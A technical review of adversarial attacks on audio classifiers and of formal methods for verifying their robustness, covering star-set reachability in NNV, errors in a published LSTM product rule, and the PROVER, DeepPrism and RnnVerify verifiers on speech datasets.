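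Digital access is realistic for a music upload because the uploader supplies the file. But the uploader rarely has the service's classifier, so the 77.9% for MAIA is more relevant than the 93.5%, and even the lower figure requires many queries. The service may also compress the file before classifying it, which could remove part of the perturbation. Few people would gain much from changing a genre tag, but they could gain more from hiding a copied song. The MAIA paper cites earlier work by Saadatpanah and colleagues in which small perturbations evaded YouTube's Content ID and another system that recognises recordings. Makers of generated music have a similar reason to attack detectors and watermarks.

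An outsider attacking a street sensor would have to play the perturbation through a loudspeaker. Sound travels about 2 cm between two samples at 16 kHz, so moving the loudspeaker by that distance can shift the perturbation by a whole sample relative to the sound it is meant to disguise. Echoes and other sensors at different distances make the attack harder. A perturbation that works on many recordings would need less precise timing. Koerich and colleagues cite work by Abdoli and colleagues in which such universal perturbations fooled several audio networks 75% to 91% of the time at SNRs of about 16 to 20 dB. According to Su and colleagues, Yakura and Sakuma designed attacks on speech recognition to withstand physical playback. Neither result shows that an attack would work on a gunshot sensor across a street. Someone who only wants a false alert can set off a firework, which a reviewer may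 also mistake for a gunshot.

Su and colleagues give the example of a burglar who stops a security system from detecting breaking glass. Their experiments assume that the attacker has the network's weights and can edit its input, which a burglar outside a house normally cannot do.

Dust, a new machine nearby or a different gain setting is more likely to degrade a factory microphone's signal than an attack is, because an intruder who could edit the signal could probably switch off the alarm directly. Researchers can measure the effect of such ordinary degradation with a benchmark of natural corruptions. They add noise, reverberation or compression to every test recording at several fixed strengths and report the accuracy at each.

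Such a benchmark measures average performance, so it can miss a rare reverberation setting under which the classifier fails a worst-case requirement. Searching among ordinary changes to the audio can also lower a classifier's accuracy surprisingly far. Kereliuk and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Sturm applied mild, random filters to music, similar to the effect of playing it through a different loudspeaker, and kept trying new ones until a classifier's score was either perfect or no better than chance.

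A factory would learn more from a proof that covers a narrow range of realistic changes to the sound than from one that covers every possible faint noise. For music uploads, a broad perturbation set makes more sense because the uploader can choose which noise to add.

### Defences

Adversarial training adds attacked recordings, with their correct labels, to the training data. It barely helped when Kereliuk and colleagues tried it in 2015. Accuracy under attack rose from 3% to 6% for the fully connected network and stayed at 21% for the convolutional one, while both lost 7 or 8 percentage points on unaltered music. The full attack was too slow to use in training, so they trained the networks on recordings altered by a faster one-step version and tested them against the full attack.

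Adversarial training has improved since. Alongside their listening study, Liu and colleagues measured a genre classifier's worst-case accuracy over several attacks. Without a defence, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 3.5%. Ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 33.0%, and limiting the training attacks by a learned measure of how similar two clips sound raised it to 46.5%, with little loss on unaltered music. Adversarial training may also help with ordinary changes in recording conditions, as *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) claims in its title, though the attacks it defines alter spectrograms.

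Esmaeilpour and colleagues replaced the neural network with a support vector machine, a simpler classifier, and fed it features from smoothed spectrograms. Attacks computed for AlexNet and GoogLeNet fooled it 42% to 60% of the time, compared with over 90% for the networks themselves. Two attacks designed for support vector machines succeeded 58% to 72% of the time, although one of them corrupts the training labels rather than the recordings. These rates include clips that the classifier would have misclassified without an attack, which make up about 40% of ESC-50. The defence also lowered accuracy, with drops ranging from about 4 points on UrbanSound8K to 11 on ESC-50.

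An operator can instead filter the sound before classifying it. In tests by Su and colleagues, reducing the sampling rate cut the success rate of their attack from 92% to 51% on the transformer, but only from 82% to 72% on the recurrent detector. Adding random noise was less effective, leaving the success rate at about 80% on both. An attacker who knows about a filter can include it in the search for an adversarial sound, so filtering may protect less than it did in these tests.

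### Attacks as an upper limit on robustness

For a given network and clip, let r be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. A successful attack of size a shows that r ≤ a. A sound proof that covers every perturbation up to size p shows that r > p. It follows that

p < r ≤ a,

provided that the attack and the proof measure size in the same way. A claimed proof at or above a must be wrong.

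The limit applies to each clip separately. In Kereliuk and colleagues' experiments with no limit on perturbation size, the SNR ranged from 0.11 to 47.6 dB, so an average is a poor guide to any one recording.

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested a standard attack, projected gradient descent, on CNN14, allowing it to change each sample by up to 0.01, which is -40 dB for a recording that peaks at 1. The network's accuracy on UrbanSound8K fell from 86% to 43%, so for at least half of the clips it had labelled correctly, it is impossible to prove that the label survives every change of that size. The clips it still labelled correctly may be robust, or the attack may have missed the changes that fool the network. The attack took only ten steps, each as large as the whole allowance, and a finer search would probably find more such changes.

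Ryou and colleagues' proofs for spoken digits cover perturbations of -90 to -70 dB, which are 30 to 50 dB quieter than this attack. The two results do not contradict each other because they concern different networks and sounds. Researchers would need to run the proof method and the attack on the same clips to find out how much of such a gap is due to real robustness and how much to weak proofs or weak attacks.

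## Proofs about recurrent audio classifiers with star sets

A proof sets a lower limit on a classifier's robustness only if the verifier is sound. Pal and Johnson set out to verify three LSTM-based audio classifiers with star sets, which describe all the values a layer can produce in a form that the next layer can process. Star sets work well for the linear parts of a network, but the rule that Pal and Johnson published for multiplying them inside an LSTM is wrong. Some of their percentages are also hard to explain.

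Their method extends *NNV*, an open-source MATLAB toolbox by VeriVITAL, a research group at Vanderbilt University. NNV computes reachable sets, which contain all the outputs a network can produce from a given set of inputs. It starts with the perturbation set around a recording, computes the reachable set of each layer in turn, and compares the class scores at the end.

### Star sets and linear maps

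A star set consists of a centre c, direction vectors v₁ to vₘ, and linear constraints on the weights α₁ to αₘ. It contains every point

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, with Cα ≤ d,

where Cα ≤ d stands for a list of inequalities such as α₁ ≤ 0.3.

In the example of the two-feature network that distinguishes a siren from a drill, the clip has features (2, 1), and each feature may change by up to 0.3. The star set for these perturbations has centre (2, 1), directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two weights, each between -0.3 and 0.3.

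A layer that computes Wx + b turns each point of a star into

(Wc + b) + α₁Wv₁ + … + αₘWvₘ.

A linear layer maps a star to another star, with a new centre, new directions and the same constraints on the weights. Every point in the new star comes from a point in the old one, so the step is exact. Convolutions and average pooling are also linear, so they work the same way.

In the example, the siren score is 3 + α₁ + α₂ and the drill score is 2 + α₁ − α₂. Subtracting the drill score from the siren score cancels α₁ and leaves 1 + 2α₂, which is at least 0.4. The star set is therefore enough to prove that the siren score stays higher, which was not possible with interval arithmetic.

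When a ReLU's input may be positive or negative, the exact method splits the star in two by adding a constraint to each half, then sets the coordinate to zero in the negative half. The approximate method encloses the result in a single, slightly larger star.

The sigmoid and tanh functions in an LSTM are curved, so exact reachability with stars is generally impossible for them. For example, applying the sigmoid to both coordinates of the points (t, 2t) bends a straight line into a curve. Stars with linear constraints have straight edges and flat sides, so no finite number of them can match the curve exactly. VeriVITAL's *Layer Types* mentions exact star reachability for only one activation function, ReLU. Pal and Johnson nevertheless describe all their audio experiments as exact-star analysis.

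### The gates of an LSTM

For each time step, a verifier has to carry the star through four operations.

1. Four linear maps combine the current input with the previous output. The verifier maps the two stars separately and then forms every possible sum of a point from one and a point from the other. This is called the Minkowski sum, and it is also a star.
2. Three sigmoids and a tanh turn the results into the three gates and the candidate value, which lies between -1 and 1.
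3. The forget gate multiplies the old memory, the input gate multiplies the candidate, and the sum is the new memory.
4. The output gate multiplies the tanh of the new memory.

Tran (2023) had already used Minkowski sums of stars to verify plain recurrent networks, which have no gates. The last two operations multiply one uncertain quantity by another, so Pal and Johnson needed a new rule for the product of two stars.

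Even a correct rule of this type would be loose, because it combines every value of one factor with every value of the other. In the network, the forget gate and the old memory both depend on the earlier inputs, and many of those combinations never occur. Including them is safe but widens the bounds, and the excess accumulates at each step. VeriVITAL's *Recurrent Neural Networks*, a tutorial that verifies a simple ReLU network, warns that this may leave more sequences "unknown" by 20 time steps.

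### Errors in the product rule

Write the two stars as c₁ + V₁α and c₂ + V₂β, where V₁α is short for the first star's weighted sum of directions, and let ⊙ mean multiplying entry by entry. Their product is

c₁⊙c₂ + c₂⊙V₁α + c₁⊙V₂β + (V₁α)⊙(V₂β).

Pal and Johnson's definition of the elementwise product of two stars has the right centre, c₁⊙c₂, but the wrong directions. It places V₁ and V₂ in opposite corners of a larger matrix of zeros. If each star has n coordinates, the centre has n entries and the new direction vectors have 2n, so they cannot be added. The definition also omits the cross terms, which multiply each star's directions by the other star's centre, and the final term, which multiplies the two sets of directions together.

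The simplest repair is to put V₁ and V₂ side by side, which makes the dimensions match but still leaves out terms. If both factors lie between 1 and 3, they can be written as 2 + α and 2 + β, with α and β between -1 and 1. Their product is 4 + 2α + 2β + αβ, which ranges from 1 to 9. The repaired rule gives 4 + α + β, which ranges only from 2 to 6. A verifier that used this rule could wrongly certify that the product never exceeds 7, although 3 × 3 = 9.

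No choice of centre and directions makes the rule exact in every case, because the product of two stars is not always a star. Let one star consist of the points (t, 1 − t) and the other of the points (s, 1 − s), with t and s between 0 and 1. Their product contains (1, 0), from t = s = 1, and (0, 1), from t = s = 0. A star that contains two points also contains their midpoint, here (½, ½). For the product to contain this midpoint, ts and (1 − t)(1 − s) would both have to equal ½, which requires t + s = 1, but then ts is at most ¼.

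A sound verifier must therefore enclose the product in a larger set. In the example with factors between 1 and 3, it could replace αβ with a new weight between -1 and 1, which gives the range -1 to 9. Other sound bounds for gate products are tighter.

Gates lie between 0 and 1, so the missing terms do less harm than in the example. When both factors stay between -1 and 1 and each centre is the midpoint of its range, the repaired rule never gives too narrow a range for any single coordinate. But the memory can grow by almost 1 at every time step, so it can become much larger than 1. If the memory is 5 and the forget gate is between 0.4 and 0.6, the product lies between 2 and 3, but the repaired rule gives only 2.4 to 2.6.

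The rule can also fail when all the numbers are small, because it distorts the relation between coordinates. Suppose two input gates are 0.5 + α and 0.5 − α, with α between -0.1 and 0.1, and their candidates are fixed at 0.8 and 0.4. The two products add up to 0.6 + 0.4α, which ranges from 0.56 to 0.64. Under the repaired rule, the α terms cancel and the sum is always 0.6. The linear maps at the next time step compute sums of this kind, so they would treat a varying quantity as fixed.

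### What the program may have computed

A program cannot run the published definition as printed, so the code that produced the percentages must use some other rule, which may be sound. VeriVITAL's *Matlab Toolbox for Neural Network Verification* lists a folder in the public repository with the code for publications that use NNV. The function that multiplies the stars would show which rule the code uses.

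A researcher could also look for errors in the program by running the network on thousands of random inputs from a perturbation set and checking that every score falls within the computed bounds. A single score outside the bounds would prove the program unsound, but the test could miss errors.

The reported runtimes suggest a simpler calculation than exact reachability. The noise experiment took about 0.26 seconds for the whole test set when every number in a sequence could vary, or less than a millisecond per sequence if that total covers all 300. It took slightly longer, about 0.31 seconds, when only one number could vary. Exact methods normally slow down as the input set grows, because they must split more stars. By comparison, in *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) gave the toolbox's exact method 15 minutes for each of 20 checks on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and it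 timed out on 9. Pal and Johnson call their runtime patterns for the vowel data "peculiar" and leave them for future work.

### Perturbations and the test for robustness

A sequence of features is a grid with one row per feature and one column per time step. Pal and Johnson perturb a single number, one row, one column or the whole grid. For a vowel recording with 12 features and 20 time steps, these perturbations affect 1, 20, 12 or 240 numbers. When they perturb only one feature, they always use the first.

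They set the perturbation size to 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of "the mean", without saying which numbers they average. Their robustness test compares the lowest score of the desired class with the highest scores of the others, as in the proof by hand.

This test discards the main advantage of a star, so it fails in the siren example just as interval arithmetic did. The verifier could instead treat the difference between two scores as one more linear map and find its lowest value. This extra step takes little computation and could have produced more proofs.

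Pal and Johnson interpret falling percentages as a sign that the network is less able to keep its accuracy, but they report no counterexamples that would rule out loose bounds as the cause. A gradient attack on the failed sequences would have shown how many were really vulnerable.

Their tables are headed "Global Robustness" but report the share of test sequences with a local proof. A global property has to hold for every possible input.

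### White, brown and pink noise

The first dataset contains half-second clips of synthetic white, pink and brown noise. White noise has equal energy at all frequencies on average, while pink noise has more energy at low frequencies, and brown noise even more. The data recipe matches *Classify Sound Using Deep Learning*, a tutorial from MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB. The tutorial generates 1,000 clips of each kind, uses 800 of each for training, and reduces every clip from 22,050 samples to 42 time steps with two features each.

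One feature is the spectral centroid, the average frequency of the sound weighted by the strength of each frequency. The other is the spectral slope, which measures how quickly the strength changes from low to high frequencies. Both describe the property that distinguishes the three kinds of noise, and the network in Pal and Johnson's experiment labelled the noises with 100% accuracy. A traffic recording with a faint siren would be far harder to classify.

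They tested 100 clips of each kind. When all features and time steps are perturbed, they report that 80.33% of the sequences are robust at 50% of the mean and 8.33% at 90%. Even a good classifier might score low at 90%, because moving the centroid of white noise far enough towards low frequencies gives it the centroid of pink noise, and the classifier should then change its answer. They do not say how large a perturbation this takes, so a reader cannot tell how much robustness is desirable.

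### Nine speakers, not nine vowels

The other dataset contains real recordings. Pal and Johnson describe it as having nine classes, "i.e., vowels", but according to the dataset's own record the classes are speakers. UCI's *Japanese Vowels*, the dataset's page in a public archive at the University of California, Irvine, states that nine men each said the same two vowels, /ae/, one after the other. The files group the recordings by speaker, numbered 1 to 9. Kudo, Toyama and Shimbo (2000), who donated the data, describe the task as distinguishing the nine speakers.

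The networks therefore identify speakers. A proof shows that a perturbation does not make the network confuse one of the nine men with another. This is relevant to voice login, but it does not show that a network can tell vowels apart. The mistake does not affect the percentages, because a verifier does not use the names of the classes.

The recordings last between 64 and 205 milliseconds. Each time step has 12 numbers that describe the broad shape of the spectrum. The LSTM identified the speaker in 93.51% of the 370 test recordings. The CNN-LSTM, which puts convolutional layers before the LSTM, reached 96.49%. The two methods in a 1999 paper by Kudo and colleagues scored 94.1% and 96.2% on the same data.

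The table gives the percentage of sequences reported as robust at the smallest and largest perturbations.

| Network | Size, % of mean | One feature, one step | One feature, all steps | All features, one step | All features, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise LSTM | 50 | 98 | 80.33 | 98 | 80.33 |
| Noise LSTM | 90 | 63.33 | 8.33 | 63.33 | 8.33 |
| Vowel LSTM | 50 | 100 | 68.21 | 100 | 74.86 |
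| Vowel LSTM | 90 | 100 | 39.02 | 100 | 8.38 |
| Vowel CNN-LSTM | 50 | 96.82 | 49.13 | 97.39 | 65.89 |
| Vowel CNN-LSTM | 90 | 96.82 | 26.58 | 97.10 | 0 |

The 100% scores for changes at a single time step do not show robustness to even a brief click in the middle of a recording. Each frame lasts 25.6 milliseconds and a new one starts every 6.4 milliseconds, so the click would change four frames rather than one.

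The CNN-LSTM's percentages also have an odd denominator. Pal and Johnson say they tested only correctly classified recordings, which would be 346 for the LSTM and 357 for the CNN-LSTM, but the percentages for both networks are fractions of 346. They may have used the LSTM's recordings for both networks, or divided by the wrong total. Either mistake would change the percentages by at most about three points.

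### Larger perturbations with higher scores

With a perturbation of 50% of the mean, the vowel LSTM scores higher when all 12 features vary (74.86%) than when only one does (68.21%), a difference of 23 recordings. The CNN-LSTM shows the same reversal at 50% and 60%, and at every perturbation size when only one time step is perturbed.

If the first feature may change by the same amount in both sets, every input in the one-feature set is also in the all-feature set. A recording that keeps its label throughout the larger set must then keep it throughout the smaller one, so true robustness could not be higher when all features change than when only the first does.

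Different scaling could explain the reversal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first feature averages 1.2 and all 12 together average 0.2. Half the mean is then 0.6 when the program perturbs the first feature alone, but only 0.1 if it uses the joint mean to perturb all 12. The first feature would change much less in the all-feature test, so that test's input set would no longer contain the single-feature test's set. The joint mean could well be close to zero, because the features can be negative as well as positive.

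The noise results count against this explanation. The centroid of white noise is thousands of hertz and the slope is tiny, so the mean of the two would be about half the centroid. The centroid would then have changed only half as much in the all-feature test, and the scores should have been higher than in the one-feature test. They are identical at all five sizes. Scaling could explain the vowel results only if the program scaled the two datasets differently.

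The verifier may have caused the reversal. An incomplete verifier can prove a property for a large set and fail on a smaller set inside it, although its bounds normally tighten as the set shrinks. An unsound product rule can make this worse. With a memory of 5 and a forget gate between 0.4 and 0.6, the repaired rule gives a lowest product of 2.4. If the gate can rise to 0.8, the rule gives 2.8, so a larger perturbation would appear safer even though the true minimum is 2 in both cases.

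A negative mean could also have reversed a feature's upper and lower limits, unless the program used the mean's absolute value. We can't distinguish between these causes from the percentages alone. Until someone checks the code, the fall from 74.86% to 8.38% does not show how robust the vowel LSTM is.

### NNV after the audio experiments

Pal and Johnson suggested video as a next step, and version 3 of the NNV toolbox, which Tumlin and colleagues presented in September 2026, handles video classifiers. It also adds malware detection, power networks, medical imaging, and financial decisions such as credit approval. It can analyse time series of varying length and check whether slight changes to a network's weights alter its answer. None of the new domains is audio, and the 2023 experiments did not include music classifiers, environmental recordings or audio generators either.

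NNV could already represent a log-mel spectrogram with the star it uses for images, and it could analyse a small convolutional siren classifier in the same steps as a photograph classifier. The new types of star in version 3 all have a centre, directions and linear constraints, and differ mainly in the shape of the data.

Size is a more serious obstacle. Tumlin and colleagues tested the video method on ten four-frame clips of handwritten digits. At each of three perturbation sizes, it proved the classifier robust on seven clips, taking about 36 seconds per clip on average, and could not decide the other three. More frames and larger images add directions to the star, which makes it slower to process. For networks too large for a proof, version 3 can use sampling to give a statistical guarantee instead.

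Of the 14 verifiers compared in VeriVITAL's *Supported Architectures & Layers*, only NNV, α,β-CROWN and StarV support recurrent networks. The same page lists vision transformers among the networks that NNV can verify, but Tumlin and colleagues say that version 3 does not yet handle attention, the mechanism that compares patches in a transformer. It also does not handle autoregressive models, which produce their output one piece at a time. It therefore cannot verify the Audio Spectrogram Transformer or WaveNet.

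A change in microphone gain would be a better first test on real sound than any of the four perturbations in the 2023 experiments. It shifts every cell of the spectrogram by nearly the same amount, so the star requires only one direction vector, with a 1 in every cell, however long the recording is. Letting every cell vary separately requires thousands of direction vectors.

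## Proofs that start from the waveform

Pal and Johnson perturbed features such as the spectral centroid, so their percentages do not correspond to any particular loudness of noise. A proof that starts from the samples covers only waveforms, and its perturbation can be measured in decibels, but the verifier has to track that perturbation through the front end as well as the network. Ryou and colleagues built PROVER, a verifier that does this for classifiers of spoken words. Classifiers of sirens and songs usually use the same front end, so most of the method would apply to them too.

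### Linear bounds for the front end

PROVER extends DeepPoly, a verification method for networks without memory. For every number the classifier computes, DeepPoly stores an interval and a lower and an upper linear bound in terms of earlier numbers. To find a lower bound on the margin between two class scores, the program replaces each number in the margin with one of its linear bounds, and repeats this for the numbers in those bounds until only the audio samples are left. Each sample has a known range, so the program can calculate a guaranteed minimum for the margin.

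The front end consists of a matrix multiplication, a squaring, a second matrix multiplication and a logarithm. The Fourier transform, which is part of the first multiplication, normally uses complex numbers, so the program computes their real and imaginary parts separately. The second multiplication adds the two squares for each tone and applies the mel filters. DeepPoly handles matrix multiplications exactly, so the front end loses precision only in the squaring and the logarithm. For a number x between l and u, the bounds on the square are

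(l + u)x − ((l + u)/2)² ≤ x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve. The lower line has the same slope and touches the curve at the midpoint. If x lies between 1 and 3, the bounds become

4x − 4 ≤ x² ≤ 4x − 3.

At x = 2 the square is 4, and the lower and upper lines give 4 and 5. At x = 1 the square is 1, but the lower line gives 0, which has no logarithm. If the lower line would drop below a small threshold, 0.00001, the program therefore moves the point where the line touches the curve until the line's lowest value equals the threshold. Here that point moves from 2 to 1.999995, so the line hardly changes.

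If x itself may be zero, the program uses zero as the lower bound. When every tone in a mel band might have zero amplitude, the band's logarithm then has no finite lower bound unless the front end adds a small constant first. Near-silent passages are therefore the hardest for this method.

For an energy e between l and u, the bounds on the natural logarithm are

log l + ((e − l)/(u − l)) log(u/l) ≤ log e ≤ 2e/(l + u) − 1 + log((l + u)/2).

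The lower line joins the ends of the curve, and the upper line touches the curve at the midpoint. Ryou and colleagues describe the two lines as parallel, but their formula gives lines with different slopes. The formula is the safe version, because a line through the midpoint parallel to the lower one would not be an upper bound. With e between 1 and 9, for example, that line would give 1.24 at e = 3.64, where the logarithm is 1.29.

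In the example, e = x² lies between 1 and 9, and the bounds on its logarithm are 0.275e − 0.275 and 0.2e + 0.609. Replacing e with its own bounds gives

1.10x − 1.37 ≤ log x² ≤ 0.8x + 0.01.

Squaring the ends of the range of x gives the interval from 1 to 9. A program using only the lower line would have to allow energies down to 0.00001, whose logarithm is −11.5.

For a single spectrogram cell, these lines give looser bounds than interval arithmetic, from −0.27 to 2.41 when the true range is 0 to 2.20. They help when several cells depend on the same sample, which is always the case because each sample affects every tone in its frame. If two cells both equal log x², for example, their difference is zero, but interval arithmetic only bounds it between −2.20 and 2.20. The lines narrow this to between −1.08 and 1.08.

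Ryou and colleagues tested PROVER on recordings of spoken digits. When they replaced its linear bounds for the square and the logarithm with interval bounds, the share of recordings it could certify fell from 86% to 61% for perturbations of −90 dB, and from 70% to 20% for perturbations of −80 dB.

### Planes for the gate products

An LSTM multiplies a gate by another varying quantity, and Pal and Johnson's published star-set rule for this operation is wrong. PROVER encloses the product between two planes. One of the products is σ(x)·tanh(y), where σ is the sigmoid function. Over the rectangle of possible values of x and y, its surface bends in different directions, and no formula gives the best plane below it, so PROVER finds a good one in three steps.

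1. It picks 100 random points in the rectangle.
2. It solves a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, for the plane Ax + By + C that lies below the surface at all 100 points and as close to it as possible on average.
3. It finds the largest amount by which the plane rises above the surface anywhere in the rectangle, and lowers the plane by that amount.

The third step makes the plane a valid bound, since a plane that fits 100 points may still cut through the surface between them. The largest violation can only occur at a corner, at a point on an edge where the slope along the edge is zero, or at an interior point where both slopes are zero. For σ(x)·tanh(y), finding the interior points means solving a fourth-degree equation. For σ(x)·y, which appears when the forget gate multiplies the old memory, there are no interior points to check.

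The plane closest to the surface may still be the wrong one for a particular proof. In the single-cell example in which PROVER raises the guaranteed difference between two outputs from −0.11 to 0.01, the true difference is never below about 0.10. The property therefore holds comfortably, and only the bounds stand in the way. Let o be the input to the output gate, c the memory, and h the output that should be larger. The program finds two different planes below h:

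flat plane: h ≥ 0.04o + 0.46c + 0.01

steep plane: h ≥ 0.13o + 0.63c − 0.17

| Input to the cell | True value of h | Flat plane | Steep plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 1.2 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The flat plane is closer on average, so the basic method chooses it. But the two outputs are closest together at an input of 1.2, where the flat plane is loose and the steep plane is nearly exact. PROVER mixes the planes, weighting the flat one 31% and the steep one 69%, and does the same for the other products. A weighted average of two lower bounds is also a lower bound, so the choice of weights cannot make the proof unsound.

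The table uses the cell's formulas, which put c between 0.23 and 0.77. Ryou and colleagues print −0.79 to 0.62, which must be a mistake, because both planes stay below the surface over the formulas' range but neither does over the printed one.

In the full method, each bound is a mixture of five planes. The program fits one plane to points from the whole rectangle and the other four to points from triangles cut off by the diagonals. For each wrong class separately, it then adjusts the mixture weights by gradient descent for up to 100 rounds, stopping as soon as the guaranteed margin is positive. The spoken-digit classifier has about 2,800 gate products per recording (2 layers × 32 units × 14.7 time steps × 3 products), each with its own planes.

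### Results on spoken digits and commands

The Free Spoken Digit Dataset contains recordings of six people reading digits, made at 8 kHz. Ryou and colleagues trained a small network on it with two LSTM layers of 32 units. The network labels 83.6% of recordings correctly. At each perturbation size, they tried to certify the first 100 recordings that the network labels correctly. With one plane per bound, they certified 86 at −90 dB and 70 at −80 dB. Mixing planes helped most at −70 dB, the loudest perturbation, where it doubled the number of proofs. Mixing also took longer as the perturbations grew, because the optimiser needed more rounds.

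The other dataset, Google's Speech Commands, has 35 words, so each proof requires 34 comparisons between scores instead of 9. The network has two LSTM layers of 50 units and correctly labels 80% of recordings downsampled from 16 to 8 kHz. Even with mixed planes, PROVER certified only 75% of the correctly labelled recordings at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB.

These shares cover only the recordings that the network labels correctly. Multiplying them by the network's accuracy gives the share of all recordings whose labels are both correct and verified, which is about 72% for digits at −90 dB and 37% for commands at −100 dB.

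The perturbations for commands are also extremely small. If a 16-bit recording peaks at full scale, a −100 dB perturbation is a third of the smallest step the format can store. The proof covers infinitely many waveforms, but at the network's sampling rate, the original is the only one that a 16-bit file can store exactly. The digit results are more meaningful because even their quietest perturbations are about one step in size.

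Longer recordings are harder to certify. Ryou and colleagues show this with images of handwritten digits, which they cut into strips and fed to an LSTM one at a time. With a 32-unit LSTM, PROVER certified 91% of the images when they were cut into four strips and 63% when they were cut into seven. Widening the LSTM to 128 units did not reduce the share certified. Errors in the bounds for an early strip grow as PROVER carries them through the later ones. The spoken digits average 14.7 frames, while a five-second recording of a siren would have 199 with the same settings.

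POPQORN, an earlier verifier for LSTMs, could not handle the speech classifiers, mainly because it was too slow. On images split into seven strips, with only the first strip perturbed, it took 2,160 seconds per image. PROVER took 65 seconds with single planes and 348 with mixed ones, and both versions proved robustness to larger perturbations than POPQORN did.

### DeepPrism on the same recordings

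Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, changed the way the planes are chosen. The two planes and the four sides of the rectangle enclose a block with a slanted top and bottom. Their program, DeepPrism, makes this block small by minimising

0.674 × height + 0.326 × tilt.

The height, which determines the block's volume, is the distance between the planes at the centre of the rectangle. The tilt is the sum of how far the corners of each plane are above or below its centre. Lin and colleagues found the weight 0.674 by trying values in steps of 0.001.

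DeepPrism adds the penalty on tilt to PROVER's approach. Lin and colleagues argue that PROVER loses precision because it computes the upper and lower planes separately, while DeepPrism solves for both at once. This cannot explain the improvement, because each term in the formula involves only one of the planes and no constraint links them, so solving for both together gives the same planes as solving for each alone. The height is not a new criterion either. With enough sample points, PROVER's average distance leads to the same plane, as Lin and colleagues more or less acknowledge.

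The penalty made a large difference in some image tests, raising the share of certified images from 45% to 83% in one. On speech, it certified about two more recordings in a hundred for most sizes, and no more for some. DeepPrism improves more when it divides each rectangle into 16 smaller ones, fits planes to each, and mixes the planes by gradient descent, as PROVER does. The table gives the percentage of recordings certified. RNN-Guard, a third verifier, uses a simpler kind of set.

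| Recordings | Perturbation | RNN-Guard | PROVER, one plane | DeepPrism, one plane | DeepPrism, 16 rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | −90 dB | 27 | 86 | 88 | 91 |
| Spoken digits | −80 dB | 0 | 70 | 72 | 85 |
| Speech Commands | −100 dB | 20 | 44 | 46 | 67 |
| Speech Commands | −90 dB | 0 | 14 | 14 | 30 |
| Speech Commands | −80 dB | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

All the figures come from Lin and colleagues, who ran the other two programs themselves. The table compares PROVER's basic version with DeepPrism's most elaborate one, so the last column overstates the advantage of DeepPrism's own idea. According to Lin and colleagues, the two programs perform similarly with mixed planes because the optimiser makes up for differences between the starting planes.

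They also state that several planes always do better than one, but their table for Speech Commands contradicts this. At −100 dB, DeepPrism certified 46% of recordings with one plane and only 31% when it divided each rectangle into two triangles. The mixture used with two triangles also includes the plane for the whole rectangle, so the best mixture cannot be worse than that plane alone. Gradient descent most likely stopped before finding a good mixture.

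The extra proofs require much more computing time. The tables give running times without a unit, but they appear to be in seconds per recording. With one plane, DeepPrism's running time is about 21 for a spoken digit and 15 for a command. With 16 rectangles, it is 236–292 for a digit and 458–682 for a command. At 458 seconds each, a million one-second clips would take one such computer more than 14 years.

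### Invariants for long recordings

PROVER and DeepPrism process one copy of the network for every time step. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) avoids the copies by using an invariant, a statement about the network's memory that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Programmers have long used invariants to reason about loops.

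The example network has one memory cell. At each step it adds the new input to the memory and replaces a negative result with zero. The inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the task is to prove that the output stays below 16 for five steps. The proposed invariant is that the memory at step t is at most 3(t − 1).

1. At step 1 the memory is 0, and 3(1 − 1) = 0, so the invariant holds.
2. If the memory is at most 3(t − 1) at some step, adding an input of at most 3 gives at most 3t, which is what the invariant allows at the next step.
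3. The output at step t is therefore at most 3t. At step 5 that is 15, which is below 16.

The second step involves only one copy of the network, however long the recording is, so an ordinary verifier for networks without memory can check it. The program, RnnVerify, also finds the invariant. It proposes limits that grow in proportion to time, weakens them if they are false, and tightens them if they are too loose to prove the property.

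On a small speaker-recognition network, RnnVerify completed a proof over 180 time steps in 2.5 seconds. RNSVerify, which unrolls the network into 180 copies, had not finished after 24 hours. Jacoby and colleagues trained this network for the comparison because RNSVerify could not handle their larger ones.

They then tested RnnVerify on six networks of about 220 neurons, each trained to tell 20 speakers apart. It proved 1,919 of 2,850 properties, or 67%, with a median time of 5.4 seconds. The other 931 results were inconclusive.

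The test was easier than certifying a voice recording. The inputs were 25 random sets of 40 numbers, each repeated unchanged at every step, so they resembled a steady hum more than speech. The networks had only two to eight memory units in each recurrent layer. Each proof also compared the predicted speaker only with the runner-up. The proofs therefore did not establish local robustness, because a perturbation could still have made the network choose one of the other 18 speakers.

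The method also does not apply to LSTMs yet, though Jacoby and colleagues expect that it could. Another weakness is that the invariant's limits grow steadily with time, while the actual memory usually does not, so RnnVerify proved fewer properties for longer sequences. A siren detector that runs all day would need a limit that stays constant after the first few steps. Limits proportional to t − 1, such as 3(t − 1), cannot do this unless they are always zero.

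### Music and environmental sound

The audio experiments with PROVER, DeepPrism and RnnVerify all used networks for speech or speaker recognition. Work on other sounds has mostly consisted of attacks. *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on classifiers of environmental sounds, musical instruments and spoken commands, using a perturbation that would be well suited to verification.

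Their attack multiplies each mel band by a number between 1 − ε and 1 + ε that stays the same for the whole clip. This roughly imitates a different microphone or room. They tested it on CNN14 and on PaSST, a transformer. Accuracy fell markedly even for small ε, and on ESC-50 and Speech Commands the attack found significantly more errors than a search through random filters. Adversarial training helped, but it slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered clips and took up to ten times as long as ordinary training.

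An attack cannot replace a proof, as one result from Dettmer and colleagues shows. At ε = 1, a filter can multiply every band by zero. The network then receives the same input for every clip and assigns the same label, which is correct for at most 2% of clips because ESC-50 has 50 equally common classes. Neither the attack nor the random search found this filter reliably, so the measured accuracy was higher than the true worst case. Dettmer and colleagues suggest using verification tools to obtain guarantees against filters, but leave this to future work.

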